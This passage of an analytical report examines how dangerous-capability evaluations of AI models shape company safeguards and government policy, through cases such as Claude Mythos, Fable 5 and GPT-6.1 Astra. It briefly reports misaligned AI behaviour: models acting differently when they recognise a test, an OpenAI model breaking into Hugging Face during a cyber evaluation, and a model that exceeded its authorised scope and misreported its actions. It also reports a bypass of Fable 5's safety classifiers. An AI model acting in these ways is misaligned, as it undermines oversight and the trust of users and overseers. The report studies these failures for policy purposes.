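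Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers who infer safety from a clean result should publish the assumptions they rely on and defend them. For a model that already exists, they list three:

- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- The tasks are good stand-ins, so that a model that can't do them can't do the dangerous thing either.
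- The testers have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

Developers also use tests to forecast what later models will do. They look for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add protections when they find them. This requires seven assumptions:

- The testers have considered the ways in which the next models could cause harm.
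- Their tasks are good measures of the precursor skills.
- A model can't acquire the dangerous ability without the precursors.
- The testers have drawn out the precursor skills adequately.
- The gap between the precursors and the dangerous ability is large enough for the testers to notice in time.
- They are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power.
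- They can turn all this into accurate forecasts.

These demands are more serious for some threats than for others. To assess misuse, testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They can have an advantage, since a developer can give them a version without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If well-equipped specialists fail, amateurs with ordinary access will probably fail too. The same result is weaker evidence that a hostile state would fail, and the testers' advantage largely disappears if the developer publishes the weights.

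If a model might act against its developer's wishes, testers would have to find something close to the limit of what it can do, including with methods no human has thought of, because there is no human attacker to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done this.

Forecasting is difficult even for misuse. Precursors and dangerous abilities might appear together if they have a common cause, and then there would be no warning. In 2026, AISI's first Mythos results went out of date within weeks, and that pace is a problem for any plan that relies on a long interval between a precursor and the dangerous ability.

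Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. That standard is severe, and it is hard to see how anyone could show they had considered every route to harm. But declaring the assumptions helps even a decision-maker who would accept much weaker support for them. In 2024, for example, OpenAI concluded that its o1-preview model couldn't meaningfully help novices to make chemical or biological weapons. Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Righetti's essay first appeared, objected that the company's test results didn't clearly establish this. A list of assumptions would show a reader where the company had relied on judgement to get from the results to its conclusion.

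### When scores drift away from ability

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they are being assessed start to pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI oversight now has this problem. Developers compete on well-known tests, so scores can rise faster than the ability the tests are meant to measure. Sometimes the test questions end up in the training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, and it is then hard to tell how much of a high score comes from skill and how much from having seen the questions before.

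A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so Gasser and colleagues exaggerate when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation during the evaluation itself. The adaptation happens in training, from one version to the next. They are more convincing when they argue that nobody has to intend this adaptation. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect an emissions test and run differently during it, a deception that American regulators uncovered in 2015. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody designed them to.

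Scores on dangerous capability tests can be too high or too low. Leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is. But a developer has less reason to push for a high score on a bioweapons test, which may bring restrictions, than on a mathematics test, which helps to sell the model. Any points that OpenAI's models gained by breaking into Hugging Face were poor evidence of the skills that their cyber test was meant to measure, although the break-in was good evidence of a more worrying skill.

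The best check on a test would be to compare its results with what happens after release. Medicine does this routinely. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, describe how reports to an American database of vaccine side effects revealed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Such comparisons are much less common in AI. Gasser and colleagues cite a NIST report from March 2026 which found that monitoring after release was still underdeveloped, so there is little evidence on how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. For catastrophic harms, the comparison would be difficult even with good monitoring, because the harms may never occur.

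### Science that has to serve a decision

Faults like these would be serious in a scientific journal, but a decision-maker usually can't wait for a better study. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, has written about this problem since the 1980s. Making Science Public's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (2014) credits her with coining the term "regulatory science" in her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch* to contrast science for policy with ordinary research, although at least one earlier author had used the phrase. Someone doing regulatory science often has to meet a deadline set by a law or a court and satisfy legislators, judges and the public, while an ordinary researcher can leave a question open for years and answers mainly to other researchers.

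Jasanoff, in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, explains that regulatory science has to meet both factual and normative demands. This is partly why critics can accuse an American agency either of using bad science or of bending good science to political ends. She also argues that advisers and officials draw the border between science and policy as they go along, by treating some questions as technical and others as political.

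Decision-makers need what Jasanoff calls a "serviceable truth", which she defines in *Back from the Brink* (Issues in Science and Technology) as a robust statement about the world that has enough support from both science and society to serve as a basis for collective decisions. How robust it must be depends on the use. In *Serviceable Truths*, Jasanoff (2015) suggests that the central question about science in a legal proceeding is how much deference it deserves in that setting, rather than how good it is.

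By this standard, AISI's first finding about Mythos was probably good enough for the ministers' letter. The ministers asked firms to take precautions that were sensible anyway, so little harm would follow if the finding exaggerated the threat. The same finding would have been a poor basis for banning the model, because the case for a ban would depend much more on whether Mythos could beat a well-defended network, and AISI had said it didn't know.

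Dangerous capability evaluations only partly fit Jasanoff's description. A release date can put a tester under time pressure, much as a legal deadline does to an agency. But the developer usually sets the date, chooses the method and interprets the result. A chemical company that disagrees with an agency can challenge its science in court, and the agency knows this when it does the work. Most evaluations of AI models have had no opponent who could challenge them this way.

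### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council distinguished risk assessment from risk management, in a study Congress had requested after bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Risk assessment uses the available facts to work out what harm an exposure may cause. Risk management is deciding what to do about it, taking into account engineering, costs, politics and social concerns as well. American regulators used this distinction for decades.

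The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors find out whether a chemical causes the harm (hazard identification), how the harm changes with the dose (dose-response assessment) and how much of the chemical people are exposed to (exposure assessment). They then combine these findings into an overall estimate of the risk, including its uncertainties (risk characterisation). Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities resemble the first step, and uplift studies partly cover the second. The equivalent of exposure would be the number of potential attackers who can use the model and the safeguards they would face.

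Assessors make value judgments well before risk management begins. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* lists 25 points in hazard identification, and 13 in dose-response assessment, where the evidence may run out and the assessor must choose between plausible assumptions. One choice is whether to give a negative result less weight than a positive one. Another is which mathematical curve to use when extrapolating from high doses to low ones. For one nitrosamine, a cancer-causing chemical, three curves put the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold difference between the lowest and highest.

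More animal experiments could hardly have measured the risks regulators often cared about, which were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The largest animal study on record at the time used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raised tumour rates by 1%. AI evaluators have much the same problem when they want to rule out rare successes.

Whoever chooses an assumption can therefore strongly influence the conclusion. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that applies the 1983 report to AI, gives an example from nuclear power. In 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its long-standing assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. According to the essay, the order cited no evidence for the change. The essay raises a similar worry about AI developers, because outsiders often can't tell how much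 the choice of test determined in advance that a model would be found fit for release.

Thresholds are the most visible of these choices in AI. In an early OpenAI study of biological risk, participants wrote answers to tasks and experts marked them out of ten. The researchers treated a score of at least eight as a sign of increased concern, but acknowledged that the number was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who did the marking. With Righetti's proposed trial, somebody would still have to decide whether a 5% success rate among non-experts justified drastic action, or whether it would take 50%.

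A less obvious choice is how much error to tolerate. The 50 failed attempts described earlier are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. At 80% confidence the limit is 3.2%, and at 99% it is 8.8%. Suppose a company's policy is to release a model only if it can rule out a success rate above 5%. With the same 50 failures, the company could release the model at 80% confidence but not at 95%. Researchers use 95% by convention, and that convention wasn't chosen with bioweapons in mind. The right level depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, so statistics can't determine it.

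The committee considered and rejected putting assessors and decision-makers in separate organisations to prevent either from influencing the other's part. It wanted agencies to keep the two tasks distinct in their reasoning and documents, but it thought a separate body would be less responsive to what regulators needed and when they needed it. Its argument applies to AI as well, because an evaluator who doesn't know whether officials are worried about a success rate of 5% or of 0.1% can't know whether to make 50 attempts or 3,000.

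## Have results changed what AI companies do?

AI companies see their test results first and can act on them without persuading anyone else, so if dangerous capability evaluations inform decisions anywhere, they should do so at these companies. Company documents show that results have helped determine which safeguards a model gets and, in one prominent case, who may use it. The documents are much weaker evidence that a capability result has ever stopped a company from building a model.

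| Decision | Test result | Rule in force | Same decision without the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards (May 2025) | Clearly better than its predecessor on stand-ins for weapons tasks, but no proof of danger | Stronger safeguards unless the model is far enough below a threshold | Probably, because Anthropic had already decided on them |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry (2025) | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice | Safeguards for any "High" model | Probably |
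| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | None that required it | Probably not |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests | OpenAI's own safety bar for release | Probably not, but these were not capability tests |

The last column is a judgement based mostly on what the companies wrote about themselves, so it could be wrong wherever they left out a motive.

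### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons of mass destruction.

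The decision began with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model was far enough below the threshold that ordinary protections sufficed, but it had improved somewhat on tasks used as stand-ins for bioweapons work. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them, because it wanted the protections ready early and expected to need practice with them.

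Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still couldn't say whether it had crossed the threshold. It released the model under ASL-3 and kept the option of going back to weaker protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

The change required Anthropic to add AI models, called classifiers, that read what users typed and what Opus 4 wrote, and blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. The classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways round them, and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them.

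Since Anthropic had already made its plan, Opus 4 would probably have got these protections without its own tests. The results for Sonnet 3.7 seem to have mattered more, because they were part of the reason for the plan. But the tests may have had their largest practical effect on Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 under the older protections. Its scores had risen less and did not approach the threshold. If it had scored as high as Opus 4, the policy would have called for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 too, so its lower scores saved Anthropic the expense of the stronger protections.

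Anthropic described the move as a precaution. But by its own account of the policy, ASL-3 was required because the company had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

### OpenAI's first "High" classification

OpenAI made a similar decision later in 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), classifies a model as "High" in biological and chemical capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but for the first time it treated a launch as High in this category and activated the associated safeguards.

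It is hard to tell how much the agent's own results contributed to this. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. Overall, however, it performed about as well on OpenAI's dangerous capability tests as older models such as o3. OpenAI also pointed to new risks that did not depend on test scores, such as those from a broader range of users.

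OpenAI had been preparing for some time. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. At the time, OpenAI promised not to release a model that crossed the High threshold unless it had strong protections. Because it had made that promise and the safeguards were nearly ready, OpenAI would probably have classified its next major launch as High even if the scores had been somewhat lower.

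### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Both companies acted without proof that their models were dangerous. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company adds safeguards unless its tests show that a model has not crossed a threshold, rather than waiting for tests to show that it has. The choice of standard matters when nobody can establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, which happens more often as models improve. Anthropic found that determining this took longer as models approached its thresholds.

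The precautionary standard makes most sense when the precaution has little downside. In the earlier example, a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and delay has a downside of 35 units. When the developer could only release or delay the model, it released it whatever the test found. Now suppose it can also add safeguards, which have a downside of 5 units and prevent 90 of the 100 units of harm. They are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5 ÷ 90, or about 5.6%.

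With the same test as before, a flagged model has a 31% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should add safeguards. A model that passes has a 2.7% chance, so the developer can release it without them. Using the test this way has an expected cost of 4.1 units, compared with 6 for adding safeguards to every model. The test, which previously had no value to this developer, is now worth 1.9 units, even though the developer still never delays a release.

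The test loses this value as models become more capable. Suppose half of new models are dangerous. A model that passes the same test would then have a 20% chance of being dangerous, far above the 5.6% threshold, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. With these numbers, the test stops affecting the choice once the developer's initial estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds about 19%.

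Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed that threshold, and it applied the classifiers anyway. It added that it might analyse a threshold in less detail once the necessary protections were in place. This is a sensible way to save effort if a company will keep the safeguards on regardless. The tests then no longer determine whether the model gets safeguards, though they can still help the company improve those safeguards or notice a worse danger.

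Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions emphasised whether a test could "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and each level of capability required a particular set of protections. The new version still lists thresholds, but puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports. An overall judgement can take account of more evidence than a threshold, but it is harder for outsiders to predict which result would oblige the company to act.

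### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a capability result changing a release. Signs of unusual ability appeared during training, and for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers didn't yet know about ("zero-day" vulnerabilities). *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that the model also solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

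Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, largely because of these abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies would get it for defensive work, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict access to the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had concluded that catastrophic risks, as the policy defines them, remained low. A company that followed only its written framework could therefore have released the model to everyone.

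Anthropic seems unlikely to have restricted Mythos without the tests, because its choice of partners makes little sense unless it knew what the model could do to their software. It may also have wanted the attention that a restricted release attracts, or better relations with the federal government. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was discussing the model with American officials while it was in two legal disputes with the government. But neither motive explains why access went mainly to organisations with important software to defend.

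Anthropic always intended the restriction on this class of model to be temporary. MeriTalk quotes the company's goal of letting users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", and Anthropic planned to introduce some of the necessary safeguards with a later Opus model. The restriction on Mythos was therefore also a way to gain time for safeguards, and a much larger precaution than the classifiers on Opus 4.

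### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further in September 2026 by cancelling a release. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on safety. The model had been due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, the following month.

OpenAI cancelled the model's launch because of its propensities rather than its capabilities. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it reported the actions it had taken. These are alignment evaluations, so the case shows that OpenAI will cancel a launch over a safety test, but not that it would do so over a dangerous capability.

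A plausible reason for the difference is commercial. Customers pay for capability, and a company can often keep selling a very capable model with filters on its dangerous capabilities. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a worse product for almost everyone. OpenAI's safety and sales interests both favored this decision, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if they conflicted.

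### Worrying results that changed little

Mythos also raised concerns about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for this is compressing two years of progress into one. The model's gains were above the trend for earlier models, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than help from AI and concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

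Part of the difficulty was that Mythos had reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most objective tests. The company had to rely more on trends, which are noisy and describe the past, and on staff surveys, which are subjective. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a claimed fourfold gain in productivity and judged it very unlikely that AI was worth as much as quadrupling staff working hours. If Redwood is right, the surveys were a poor guide to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, which was what the company most needed to measure.

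Anthropic responded to this risk by continuing to monitor it. Withholding Mythos from the public did little to reduce the risk, because an AI that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the company that built it, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely for six weeks. The doubtful result had no obvious effect on this internal use, which mattered most for the risk.

The wording of a threshold can also allow a company to conclude that a worrying result doesn't cross it. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that could "significantly help" capable groups make new weapons far more destructive than past ones. The company conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos and many other models already met this description because they made such groups more productive. It interpreted the threshold as requiring much more help, comparable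 to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text.

Anthropic had evidence that Mythos fell short of the larger step. In a trial with biology PhD graduates, neither the participants nor the model working alone produced a plan for a catastrophic scenario without critical shortcomings. Experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic's interpretation may well be right, but the company settled on it after seeing the results.

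*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos's risks later than its own policy required. Outsiders can still learn from an analysis published after a model is deployed, but they can't use it to question the deployment beforehand.

METR (2026) checked in more detail whether a company's evidence supported its conclusion. In May it published a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which had concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

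METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from after the model's release, and its reasons included its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's published evidence. Anthropic seems to have been right, but it hadn't shown that it was. Critics made a similar complaint in 2024 about OpenAI's conclusion on o1-preview. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the review may have improved the company's account of its decision, but it came too late to affect the release.

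### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got a much closer look later that year. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

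METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the main measure, a combined score from many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

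Those figures depend on some disputable choices. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

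A threshold of two falls well inside METR's confidence interval, so the standard of proof a company used mattered more than any small correction to the estimate. A company that required proof of crossing the threshold would conclude that it had not yet done so, while a company that had to rule out crossing it would act as though it had.

In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*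 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Readers can't fully check this disagreement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

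That guards against a misleading summary, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and recognised that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

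The redactions limited what outsiders could learn much more than what Anthropic could, because the company had all the data and a second opinion on it. The result also seems to have surprised the METR team that produced it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a good sign that the evaluation produced knowledge, because an evaluator who only wanted to confirm a view would be unlikely to end up with a different one.

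### A threshold met in advance, and a delay

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had already concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

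METR's work may have prompted the statement, but the dates alone don't establish that. Anthropic's reasoning allowed it to accept the threshold without conceding that its August judgement had been wrong. Acting on a forecast goes further than acting when danger can't be ruled out, because the company no longer needs even an ambiguous result from an existing model. Test scores inform such a forecast, but no single score determines it.

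At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of development, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Brinsa reports that in September, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down, he named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern. He held that view before METR finished its assessment, so he might well have ordered the delay without it, although he could already see the internal data METR was examining.

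## What do governments make evaluation results do?

An AI company that acts on a test score has usually run the test, interpreted the result and decided what to do itself. Governments divide these jobs between different bodies, and each government has divided them differently.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sees the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | The NSA and other agencies | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | A designation, then a request for early access |
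| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer | The public sees a summary | Fines if the developer breaks its own published framework |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | The Commission's AI Office | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can restrict the model or fine the company |
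| UK | AISI, by agreement with developers | The developer, the government and often the public | Nothing automatic |

Of the four arrangements, only the European one gives officials clear legal power to keep a model off the market because of a test result. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless used an export law to take two models off the market.

### How the American order came about

American officials were already testing some models under voluntary agreements. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The White House was meanwhile drafting an order that would have asked developers for access up to 90 days before release.

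President Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on May 21, with technology executives present, but canceled the event hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had just spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and his own adviser David Sacks. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

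Trump signed a shorter version of the order on June 2. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving it. Officials were worried that attackers could use models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 against critical infrastructure, and executives at several large AI firms argued that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. But Sacks secured a 30-day window and a voluntary scheme, and he and another official pushed for the clause against licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

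Evidence about Mythos therefore probably helped get the order to Trump for approval. It is unclear how much formal tests contributed, because Anthropic had also announced real flaws in widely used software, which may have alarmed officials more than any test score. But the main terms came from bargaining. No benchmark could show whether the government needed 30 days or 90, and WIRED's sources say Trump approved the shorter period once he felt enough of the industry supported it.

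### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order sets out a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, working with other offices, build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a threshold for designation.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
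4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The section ends with a ban on using it to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The president gave up little by including this ban because, as Just Security pointed out, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

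The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order doesn't specify what happens after the 30 days, or what officials should do if they find that a model is dangerous. A high score leads only to a request for a closer look, which the developer can refuse.

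Even if the score has no effect on the release date, it could help defenders decide which models to focus on. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, officials can use it during the 30 days to find some of those flaws and have them repaired before attackers get access to it. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the scheme could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government would also collect sensitive details about models in one place, which could attract thieves. The order provided no new funding.

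### The export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about this.

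On June 12, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

Officials had much reassuring evidence by then. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of tasks. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested the model and approved its release.

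Amazon's finding proved that a bypass existed, but it was much weaker evidence that the bypass made anyone more dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other available models.

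The administration gave a different reason. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company replied that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. If the official's account is accurate, the finding started the episode but Anthropic's response decided the outcome, and better evidence about the bypass might not have changed much. The decision also had no interagency review. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

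The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied it to all foreign nationals. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who sends prompts to Fable receives only its answers, not the model itself.

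The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The finding did change the product and arguably made Fable slightly safer, but Anthropic could have made the same change without a shutdown of almost three weeks.

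OpenAI, the next company to release a model, was more cautious. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, then released it widely on July 9 after officials agreed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the voluntary scheme had become voluntary "in name only", because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. The role of testing is less clear. In the passage the think tank quotes, OpenAI gives the government's request as its reason for the limited release and doesn't mention a test result, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had found something in GPT-5.6 or only wanted more time.

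### The secret framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework for early access was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and the next day officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. The White House did not release it to the public, although the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

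The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether developers could still share models with other governments. The answer would matter to Britain because AISI depends on early access. Officials had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI appeared in July.

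Three people familiar with the framework said it would exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). One argument for starting with closed models is that the best of them are more capable than open-weight models. But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or repair its safeguards once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one.

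There are good security reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Publishing a detailed test of hacking skill might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it considers most promising. Secrecy would also prevent developers from training on the questions or tuning a model to score just below the threshold. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) concluded that some of the secrecy might be unavoidable.

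These reasons don't apply to the rules around the benchmark, because attackers would learn very little from a review deadline or an appeals procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but points out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, alongside secret methods of assessment. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, set a deadline after which the developer may release the model, and allow appeals.

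Groups that rarely agree about regulation share this complaint. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the companies or the trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for publication in September. Smaller developers have a further grievance because their largest competitors saw the rules first.

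### One agency sets the standard and applies it

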